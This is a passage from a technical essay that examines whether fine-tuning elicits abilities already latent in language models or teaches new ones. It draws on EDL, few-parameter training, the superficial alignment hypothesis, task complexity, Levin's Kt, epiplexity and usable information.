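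(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

At first this grows in proportion to n, because a model that knows only a few concepts seldom gets to use them. It peaks at about 0.3Δ when n is roughly 1.79K. With a hundred concepts, the peak comes after about 179 examples, when the model has met about 83 of them, whereas meeting all hundred takes an average of 519 examples. Donoway and colleagues describe the peak as coming near full coverage, but by their own formula it comes much earlier when there are many concepts. (Whether a model that has learned all the parts of a skill has thereby learned the skill is a separate question.)

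### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues report their main experimental results alongside the theory, and a companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), presents the experiments. These used Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a collection of simple children's stories. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. The two curve shapes appeared across models and tasks. In many elicitation cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of the model's best performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

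As a control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among the questions, and EDL fell to nearly zero. Shuffling preserves the labels' format and frequency but breaks their connection to the questions. The result confirms that EDL measures a predictable pattern in the task rather than the effort spent on training. It can't show whether the model had already learned that pattern, because eliciting and teaching both need labels that fit their questions.

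The experimenters also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. They divided EDL by the number of parameters that LoRA trains, and found that LoRA became noticeably worse than full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. A rank-1 correction with 8,192 trainable parameters would therefore begin to fall short at about 80 to 800 bits in an elicitation task, but only above 8,000 bits in a teaching task.

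The teaching threshold could plausibly be a storage limit. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is the same order of magnitude as the threshold. But the elicitation threshold can't be a storage limit, because the same number of parameters can hold at least ten times as much in a teaching task. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of both thresholds open. LoRA may need a minimum number of parameters to steer a model at all, however little information the task requires. Dividing a small EDL by that minimum would give a low threshold. In that case, the hundredfold gap between the thresholds would largely reflect the difference in EDL and would not be independent evidence for two kinds of change.

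The best evidence for the view comes from an experiment in which researchers taught a model the relevant skill beforehand. For example, they trained a model on multiplication written with an operator symbol before measuring its EDL on a task that needed multiplication. This preparation changed the EDL curve from the teaching signature to the elicitation signature and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred. Most comparisons between eliciting and teaching use different tasks, which may also differ in length, difficulty and format. This experiment changed what the model knew and kept the task the same, so it is good evidence that earlier learning causes the difference.

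### Changing very few parameters

If an ability is already in a model, a very small change might be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 percent took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped (logistic) curve described the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across several tasks, model sizes and model families.

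The parameters were chosen at random, so the experimenters could not have given the model information about the task by choosing them. A hundred 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, far less than the base model must contribute for the task to succeed. Still, "up to half" describes the most favourable cases, and the researchers presented parameter counts only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

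Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trainable parameters still further. Their method breaks each frozen matrix down into its dominant directions and recombines them using a short list of trainable numbers. Many matrices can share the same list. By training just 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, they raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

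This gain may depend partly on the test conditions. For another set of experiments, Morris and colleagues took their baseline from an earlier group's evaluation, in which the same model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before this training. Their results on harder problems are more convincing. Across GSM8K and five harder mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent when all 7.6 billion were trained. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, far too little to store the contents of an algebra course, yet they produced about two thirds of the improvement from training all the parameters. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen had seen similar problems during pretraining.

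But those results came from fine-tuning by reward. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned the same model by examples with the same 13 parameters, it reached only 83 percent on GSM8K. With 120 parameters, it reached 95 percent with rewards and 84 percent with examples. They suspect that a written solution contains many details unrelated to whether it is correct, and that the model has to absorb them all because nothing marks the important ones. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer, but that bit is about correctness. Whatever the explanation, the number of parameters needed depends on the training method as well as on what the model already has. The reward results are also an incomplete check on EDL, because Donoway and colleagues have so far worked out their theory only for fine-tuning by examples.

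*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance. Counting the bytes in an update is similar to measuring task complexity, which fits more naturally with a difference of degree between eliciting and teaching than with a difference of kind.

### How much a model can learn from one label

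Donoway and colleagues explain why so few examples can be enough for elicitation by imagining a learner with m possible rules, all equally likely at first, and an example that fits only one of them. Seeing the label removes log m bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the label is only "yes" or "no". They conclude that the label and the rule can have log m bits of mutual information even when the label's entropy is small.

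This is a mistake, because a yes-or-no label can provide at most one bit about the rule on average. The average information a label provides about the rule is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot exceed the entropy of either the label or the rule. A label's entropy is the average number of bits needed to send it, which is at most one for a yes-or-no label.

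Their claim is true of some individual labels. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules and, for a particular question, one gives "yes" while the other 1,023 give "no". "Yes" has a probability of 1/1,024, so it carries 10 bits and identifies the rule. "No" carries only about 0.0014 bits, because it rules out a single rule. On average, the answer carries about 0.011 bits. It is better to choose questions that divide the remaining rules in half, because each answer then carries one bit and ten answers identify the rule.

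The formal proposition behind the claim also has a problem. It assumes that only one rule fits the observed label and that every possible label has the same number of rules behind it. Each label therefore has exactly one rule, which makes the number of rules equal to the number of labels and leaves no difference between the two logarithms the proposition is supposed to contrast. In a footnote and an appendix, Donoway and colleagues correctly say that the information a model takes from training data cannot exceed what the data contains.

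A sounder argument leads to much the same conclusion about elicitation. An ideal learner would give each possible rule a weight and predict by taking a weighted average over the rules. If each rule gives definite answers and the correct rule starts with weight w, the learner needs at most −log₂ w bits to encode all the labels, however many there are. This is because the probability it assigns to the full sequence of labels is the combined weight of all the rules that would produce that sequence, which is at least w. The total is at most 2 bits if the correct rule is one of four equally likely candidates, and 8 bits if it is one of 256. A real model trained by gradient updates is not an ideal learner, but the comparison gives "latent" a reasonable meaning, which is that the base model already gives substantial weight to the right way of responding, so a few examples can select it.

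With four options, a one-letter label carries at most two bits of information on average. This limit also helps explain why Greenblatt and colleagues needed many more examples to unlock multiple-choice performance than to unlock written solutions.

### Training settings, answer formats and rare skills

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. If an experimenter cuts the learning rate (the size of each update) to a tenth, losses will usually fall more slowly on the first pass and their sum will be larger. Both runs in the table could have come from the same model trained at different learning rates. Further passes over the data may still bring down the final test loss, but they cannot change the first-pass losses.

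Donoway and colleagues call this dependence "not a defect but a feature", since some procedures extract information more efficiently than others. They recommend using the same procedure throughout a comparison. This is reasonable for comparing two models on one task, but less so for comparing two tasks, because the procedure may suit one task better than the other. The dependence also means that a claim that an ability was latent is incomplete without a description of the training.

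EDL also doesn't show how a model improved. A model that has learned to multiply could have the same EDL as one that has found a shortcut that works on the test. Donoway and colleagues accept this, and say they measure the flow of information during training, not understanding or the form knowledge takes inside a model. Measuring that flow may be enough for some safety decisions, such as whether to publish a model's parameters.

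The format of the answers causes a more practical problem. A model may need to learn to begin with "The answer is" before it learns anything about the subject. Suppose that in the slow run, an unfamiliar format adds 3 bits to the first loss and nothing afterwards. EDL per example is then 3.0, 1.6 and 1.4 bits after the first three examples, so an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the run was elicitation. It then rises to 1.7 bits after six examples before falling again. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format first. Either works well when format and content are easy to separate, as with a number at the end of a sum. They are harder to separate in tasks such as writing a proof, where knowing how to set out an argument is part of the ability.

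A skill that few test questions require can also be hard to detect. If a new rule saves one bit on 5 percent of the questions, it improves the average loss by only 0.05 bits per question. Training could therefore teach a model a dangerous skill from scratch while adding little to its overall EDL. An evaluator can avoid this by testing only on questions that require the skill, but has to know in advance which skill to look for.

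EDL from one training run is only an estimate, because it depends on which examples the experimenter happened to draw and in what order. The relative uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it is greatest for very small training sets, which matter most for claims that a single example unlocked an ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variation between runs.

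### Already present or quickly learned

The experiment on teaching a skill beforehand shows that a model which has the relevant skill can produce the elicitation signature. To infer the skill from the signature, one must also show that nothing else produces it. Learning a new but simple rule might. Suppose a model is trained to answer "dax" for even numbers and "blick" for odd ones. It cannot have learned this convention from its pretraining text, but it might pick it up from a handful of examples. A defender of the two-kinds view could reply that the model already knew about odd and even numbers and needed only the new words. That may well be true, but one can describe almost anything a model learns quickly as a new arrangement of things it already knew. If every such description counts as elicitation, fast learning is no longer evidence of elicitation.

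Slow learning is not a reliable sign of teaching either. The password-locked models were slow to recover their multiple-choice performance, although they had the ability all along. In the coupon collector model, EDL per example rises entirely because there are many separate concepts, each of which takes only one example to learn. The mathematics is the same whether the model lacked those concepts or already had them in latent form. If a task drew on a hundred latent abilities that each needed its own example to unlock, EDL per example would rise and fall exactly as if the model were learning a hundred new facts.

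The two signatures may even be parts of the same curve. Suppose the loss on new examples falls exponentially towards its final value during a single pass through the data. Call the total improvement A, and let τ be the number of examples it takes for the remaining gap to shrink to about 37 percent of its size. EDL per example is then approximately

(Aτ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/τ)e^(−n/τ)],

which is the coupon collector formula with A in place of Δ and τ in place of K. It always rises and then falls, with a peak at about 1.79τ. If τ is 100, the peak comes at about 179 examples. If τ is half an example, the peak falls below one example, so the experimenter sees only the decline. The fast run in the table is a case of this kind. An experimenter whose smallest training set has 500 examples would also miss the rise when τ is 100, and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

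On this simple model, dividing total EDL by the improvement gives τ, so both proposed signatures measure how many examples the learning takes. Not all learning is exponential, and a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement might indicate that the model is building something new. But a rise in EDL per example doesn't distinguish that pattern from an ordinary exponential curve with a large τ.

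EDL is therefore better evidence of how much training data an ability requires than of whether the ability was already there. The experiments show that the difference can be enormous, but even a hundredfold gap between thresholds could appear on a continuous scale if most of the tasks came from its two ends. To help decide between two kinds of change and a continuous scale, an experimenter could train copies of a model on ten, a hundred or a thousand multiplication problems before measuring EDL on the target task. If EDL fell abruptly at some point, that would support two kinds of change, while a steady decline would suggest that the earlier training had gradually made the ability latent.

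## The view that the difference is a matter of degree

If earlier training on multiplication did gradually make the ability latent, then "latent" and "absent" would be the two ends of a scale. Some researchers already treat them this way. They measure how much they have to add to a model before it does a task well, which can range from a few words to a file as large as the model. This measure grew out of an argument about a bolder claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis.

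### A hypothesis with undefined terms

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMa on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves, in the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of leading chatbots of the time. They judged the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 percent of the prompts. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

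To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, their word for fine-tuning a model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if this is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

They did not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". In an early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a critic found the wording a bit vague and attacked the prediction about small sets of examples instead. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, read the hypothesis as implying that a few examples should saturate a model's performance on a task, so that further examples add nothing. They fine-tuned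 Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples and found that the score P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant that they fitted to each case. If b is 4, for instance, sixteen times as many examples double the score. No score can follow such a law past 100 percent, but the models did not level off after a handful of examples either.

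Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured different things. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 word problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K-trained copy solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same questions, using the judging prompt from LIMA, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's response in 84.4 percent of cases and the other's in 0.24 percent. In a separate analysis of errors, formatting mostly stopped improving after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling.

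A supporter of the hypothesis can accept all these figures. A model could not learn English and arithmetic from a thousand word problems, so the second copy must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues could grant this and still insist that the model reasons better than before, because the two sides mean different things by "capability".

Nathan Lambert, who writes and lectures on fine-tuning, rejects the hypothesis in his slides, where he presents it as the strong version of the idea that such training is "just style transfer" and responds "Boooo." He also rejects it in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from his newsletter Interconnects, but he argues there that training after pretraining extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already in the base model. This sounds much like the hypothesis without the claim about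 style. He admits in the essay that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a few examples showing only the form of an answer are enough to teach a small model that form, and that fine-tuning by reward then improves its reasoning. This result has the same ambiguity. Either side could cite it, because it doesn't show whether the rewards elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

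### The shortest program that does the job

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues, replaces the disputed terms with a measure of program length. It defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average on inputs drawn at random with those probabilities. The task complexity C(T, δ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T. Complexity depends on the target score δ, since a program that solves half of a set of word problems may be far shorter than one that solves nine tenths of them.

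Next, they let the program use a model. C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can read and run a model with parameters θ, which do not count towards its length. The saving is the information that the model contains about the task at that level of performance:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

Suppose the shortest program that translates well into French is 10 billion bits long, or 1 million bits long if the program can use a certain model. The model then contains 9.999 billion bits of information about translating into French that well.

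A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can get it to a score of δ. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a model, but a pretrained model is adaptable to them with small b and high δ.

This measure sorts the clear cases correctly. A program that unlocks a password-locked model can be short, because it needs to do little more than supply the password. A program that recites a thousand entries of the invented telephone directory needs about 33,000 bits, or about 33 bits per entry, regardless of which base model it can use.

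Supporters of the hypothesis had made arguments that seemed hard to compare. Some pointed to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters must change, and others to what a good prompt achieves without changing any parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each approach into a program. They count the bits in its Python script and in any data or parameter files the script loads, and treat standard software libraries as part of the computer.

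A program built from examples contains them in compressed form. It uses the same compression Alice used to send labels to Bob, but it has to include the training questions as well as the answers. When the program runs, it repeats the training as Bob did and then answers the test questions with the fine-tuned model.

A program built from adapter weights stores the trained LoRA correction at 16 bits per trained parameter, so a rank-1 correction with 8,192 trainable parameters takes 131,072 bits. One variant reduces this size by choosing the rank and numerical precision during training. A program built from a prompt stores the text in compressed form, decodes it at the start, and places it before every question, without changing the model's parameters.

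### What adaptation costs in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three base models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion, on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that can be checked automatically, such as writing only in lower case. For each model and task, they built many programs and kept those that no other program matched or beat on both length and score.

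| Base model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | about 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion bits | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. So a few thousand bits made a large difference. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), while pretraining had used tens of terabytes of text.

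Much of a very short program is ordinary code. The script that runs an unadapted model takes 2,952 bits, and the scripts that supply prompts take 3,704. If the 4,358-bit program used a prompt, the compressed prompt took up only 654 bits, or about 80 bytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that switching programming languages changes every task's complexity by at most a constant. A constant of a few thousand bits is negligible beside a megabyte, but it could reorder the shortest programs, which look most like elicitation.

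Repeating the procedure on models with random parameters helps show what pretraining contributes. The best program got a random Olmo3-7B to only 1.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained one. On IFEval the scores were 26.6 and 68.5 percent. This gap is smaller, presumably because incoherent text can still satisfy some IFEval instructions, such as avoiding commas.

A longer program could bring the random model up to 67.6 percent by including a complete copy of the fine-tuned model, which takes 112 billion bits (seven billion parameters at 16 bits each). With the pretrained model, 5 million bits are enough to reach the same score, more than 20,000 times fewer. This suggests that pretraining supplies nearly everything, but it doesn't measure how much, because nobody knows the shortest program that can do school arithmetic without a model.

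SmolLM3's figure of 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, is almost certainly far more than the model needs to reach its best score, so it is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability before fine-tuning. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up roughly 50 billion bits, so this program is in effect a complete fine-tuned replacement for the model. It came from training on data that take up about 30 million bits by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own estimate. A program that contained the data and repeated the training with the same settings should produce the same parameters and be less than a thousandth as long.

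They also compared these base models with the finished assistants that developers had made from them by post-training, the training that follows pretraining. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. Beyond about 10,000 bits, longer programs hardly improved the finished assistants' scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to explain what it means for post-training to "resurface" what a model learned in pretraining. The good performance was already reachable, but only with a long program, and post-training made it reachable with a short one.

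Part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. Resurfacing can explain the rise from 58.4 to 82.8 percent only if the base model could have reached the higher score with some program that nobody found. SmolLM3's post-training was also substantial, using 37.5 billion different tokens.

### No principled place for a line

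The restated hypothesis still contains two vague phrases, a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether a program of 1,000 bits that reaches 90 percent accuracy would count as superficial. They see no principled way to choose a cut-off, so they study the whole trade-off between program length and score.

Olmo3-32B reached 72.2 percent with a program of 4,358 bits and 78.4 percent with one of 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long. If the short program elicited an ability and the last six points had to be taught, it is hard to say at what length between the two the teaching began. The change of method doesn't clearly mark the point either. The shortest programs used prompts, those of middling length used examples, and the longest used adapter weights, but the same few examples can go into a prompt or be used for gradient updates, with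 about the same number of bits.

This view also resolves the disagreement over saturation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in the definition because the last few points on a task may need any amount of information. Raghavendra and colleagues can therefore be right that performance keeps improving with more examples, even if Zhou and colleagues are right that a small set improves it a lot.

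Another, weaker critique comes from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show when the experimenter adapts only its output layer, the last step, which turns activations into token scores. By that standard, reasoning is not superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than others they had found. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if adapting the last layer is enough to elicit it.

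Without a limit on b and δ, the restated hypothesis is very hard to refute. A task that needs a gigabyte would not refute it, because that task is only one point on a curve and the hypothesis is only about "many" tasks. Also, something measured on a continuous scale can still change abruptly, as water does when it freezes at a particular temperature. If a model's best possible score stayed low over a long range of program lengths and then jumped, the jump would be a natural place to draw the line between eliciting and teaching.

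It would be hard to establish such a leap, because a task's complexity is the length of its shortest program, and no general procedure can find that program for every task. Experimenters can only build programs and report the best ones. A working 4,358-bit program, for example, shows only that the complexity is at most 4,358 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining a few batches of examples with trained weights for each update. This did not help, and they say it is unclear whether their programs were already close to the shortest or the idea was poor.

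Mathematics offers little help in proving lower bounds on task complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi and colleagues, recalls Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it cannot prove that a particular string of bits has no shorter program. Nearly all long strings are nevertheless that complex. Printing a given string is one kind of task, so the same limit applies to task complexity. An evaluator can therefore show that a dangerous ability takes little information to bring out, but can hardly ever show that it takes a lot.

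Defenders of the scale can reply that it ranks cases even without a threshold, and that people who need a threshold can choose their own. A company worried about a stranger with a few kilobytes of expert text can ask what score a model could reach with that much text, and one worried about a rival laboratory can ask the same about gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the idea to the release of model parameters, reasoning that publishing a model that contains little information about an unsafe task does not make the task easier. This is a good reply, but the rankings are only as reliable as the search for short programs. If the best known program takes 4,000 bits for one ability and a million for another, finding a 3,000-bit program for the second would reverse the order.

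### Short programs that run for a very long time

A more serious objection is that length does not measure computation. AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. As Finzi and colleagues point out, the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program can carry out the learning procedure. If the rules take 300 bytes and the self-play code takes, as a guess, 5,000 bytes, then a program of 42,400 bits can train a network and then play expert chess.

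A model cannot contain more information about a task than the task's complexity, because C(T, δ | θ) is never negative. So a model that plays expert chess contains at most 42,400 bits of information about how to do it. But AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters, and 20 million parameters at 16 bits each would take up 320 million bits, over 7,500 times as much.

The 42,400-bit program plays expert chess without using the model at all, and it is much shorter than the 1.2-million-bit program that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4 percent on school arithmetic. Judged by length, expert chess would therefore count as nearly latent in every model, including one that has never encountered chess and one with random parameters.

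Many other tasks have the same problem. Whenever a short program can check an answer, a slightly longer one can find it by trying every possible answer. A program that checks mathematical proofs can be short, so a short program could also prove any provable theorem, given enough time. The complexity of proving theorems is therefore small, even if mathematicians have worked on them for a long time.

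Leonid Levin proved the general principle behind these cases in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). Processing one object cannot increase the information it contains about another, apart from small constants. He compared this to an interrogation: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". By this standard, the rules of chess already contain full information about the best move in every position, because they determine it, although working it out may take longer than anyone can wait.

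Vergara-Browne and colleagues also leave out the work of finding a program, since they measure only the finished one. Morris and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic with just 13 numbers, but they needed fine-tuning by reward to find them. That search required hardware and training problems, whereas someone who is given the numbers needs almost nothing else.

### Putting a price on running time

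One remedy is to include time in the measure. Levin's version, which he called Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. In bits, it is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)],

taken over all programs p that output x. This barely changes the result for chess. If the self-play program runs for 2^80 steps, its time adds 80 bits to the 42,400. That many steps, about 1.2 × 10^24, is roughly five times the computation that went into pretraining Olmo3-7B, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. Three telephone numbers would cost more bits. Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games of chess, and even a program that took one step for each of them would add only about 400 bits.

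*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains Levin's good reason for using the logarithm of the running time. One can search for an unknown program by running all programs at once and giving each program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. If the right program needs t steps, the search takes about 2^l × t steps, and the logarithm of this is l + log₂ t. One more bit of length doubles the search time, just as doubling the program's running time does. Kt is therefore a sensible measure of difficulty for someone who has to search blindly. But someone who already has the self-play script only has to run it, which takes 2^80 steps, and the logarithm of that number is not a useful measure of the computation required.

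A cap on running time works better. The survey *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) distinguishes measures of this type, which consider only programs that finish within a fixed time, from Levin's, which counts time toward the total. Applied to tasks, the capped measure would be the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score in at most t steps per answer. If t allows a minute per move, the program has no time to repeat AlphaZero's training, so it must include the trained network or get it from a model. A model that plays expert chess could again contain hundreds of millions of bits of information about the task.

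The network lets AlphaZero search far fewer positions during a game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading chess program that it beat, examined about 70 million. Pretraining may help language models in a similar way. Finzi and colleagues mention Achille and Soatto's proposal that, for some kinds of problem, what a learner keeps from past data serves to reduce the time it needs for new tasks.

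A cap creates its own problems. A strict limit per answer would rule out the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues built from examples, because these fine-tune the model before they answer anything. It would still allow prompts and adapter weights, but the same ability might then appear far more complex. As the cap rises gradually, the complexity of expert chess drops suddenly from as much as hundreds of millions of bits to 42,400 once the cap is high enough to allow self-play, even though the model has not changed.

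A cap does not help with the telephone directory either. A computer program produced its numbers, and such programs normally use a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long run of digits that look random. The generator and seed together make a short, fast program that would output the whole directory well within any reasonable cap, so by this measure the directory contains far fewer than 33 bits per entry. But no language model could find the seed of a secure generator from the numbers, so in practice it would have to memorise them.

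### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to handle cases like these. They consider every program that can predict a kind of data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + expected bits to encode the data with its predictions.

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. The expectation covers all the data that the source might have produced, so the observer can't do well just by happening to have the right seed for one output. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has almost as much time-bounded entropy as it has bits, and almost no epiplexity. A directory made with such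 a generator is therefore correctly classed as nearly all randomness to be memorised.

The limit T covers both training and prediction, whereas usable information, a related measure, limits only the predictor. T therefore accounts for the computation needed to find a good model, which plain task complexity leaves out. It also accounts for AlphaZero. For an observer who cannot run the self-play, the network contains a great deal of structure that the rules do not, and the computation created that structure.

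Finzi and colleagues reproduced the sudden drop in complexity on a small scale. They trained models on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and that change at every step according to their own state and their two neighbours' states. The rule they used is simple, but it produces patterns that form, travel and collide. The models had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. With a modest amount of computation, the best models predicted the final row directly, and they learned more structure as computation increased, probably rules of thumb about how the patterns move. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that wrote out intermediate rows did better. The measured epiplexity then fell abruptly, most likely because this model only had to learn the simple rule and apply it repeatedly.

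Finzi and colleagues think such reversals are uncommon, and that more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data. Still, the experiment supports the argument about chess. The amount of computation available can affect whether a system seems to need a large body of learned knowledge or only a short rule, and the change from one to the other can be abrupt even when computation increases smoothly.

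Epiplexity does not yet give a scale from eliciting to teaching. It measures all the structure in a body of data, whether or not that structure helps with the task in question. Finzi and colleagues define a version that takes an existing model as given, as the comparison requires, but they did not make it a focus of their work. Epiplexity is also laborious to measure, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither existing method of estimating it naturally produces a low-compute signal for each batch of training data.

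Somebody also has to choose the time limit, and the result depends on that choice. An expert chess model may be worth hundreds of millions of bits to someone with a laptop and a minute per move, but a company with the computing power to repeat the self-play could replace the same model with a script of about five kilobytes.

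## The view that what a model knows depends on how it is read

A time limit is one of several choices an experimenter must make before measuring what a model knows. To find out whether a model knows who wrote a certain novel, an experimenter can ask it once, sample a thousand answers, give it the opening of an encyclopaedia article, or train a probe on its activations. These methods often give different results for the same model and novel. One response is to look for the method that gives the true answer. Another is to say that "the model knows this" is true or false only once the speaker specifies a method and a limit on resources, just as "these two events happened at the same time" is true or false only relative to a reference frame.

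### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that suits the second response. They imagine an army that has intercepted encrypted messages from its opponent. With unlimited computing power the army could break the code, so by Claude Shannon's standard measure, mutual information, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans. But the army learns almost nothing from them if it has only ordinary computers.

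To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues start from a class of predictors, V. Each predictor in V takes an input X and returns probabilities for a target Y. Let H_V(Y | X) be the smallest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the smallest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

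Suppose each message orders an attack or a retreat, equally often, and V contains programs that can read English but cannot break codes. Without a message, the best of them gives each order a probability of one half and has a loss of 1 bit. It does no better with an encrypted message, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A decrypted message lets it predict the order with certainty, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If V contained every possible function, including those that break the code, both versions of the message would give 1 bit, and usable information would equal mutual information.

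Decrypting a message is pure computation, and Levin's principle that processing adds no information also holds for mutual information. This is the data processing inequality, which states that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. Usable information can still increase, because the restriction applies only to the final predictor and not to any processing done beforehand. This can happen without encryption too. Suppose we toss two fair coins, record each as 1 or −1, and let Y be whether they match. A predictor that can only add up weighted inputs gets 0 bits about Y from the two coins, since neither coin alone makes a match more likely. If we add the product of the two numbers as a third input, the same predictor gets 1 bit, because the product is 1 exactly when the coins match.

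Each layer of a language model does this kind of work for the layers after it. Mutual information therefore doesn't help decide what a model knows. A novel's title determines its author, so in Shannon's sense the title already contains full information about the author. The activations that a model computes from the title also contain full information, as long as different titles produce different activations, so by this measure even a model with random parameters knows every author. Training changes how simple a predictor can be and still identify the author from the activations, which can be measured only for a specified class of predictors.

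### Ranking the answers by different scores

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to give a number to each possible answer. They pair every correct answer to a question (there may be several, such as "NYC" and "New York City") with every plausible incorrect one. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order:

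K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that scoring method.

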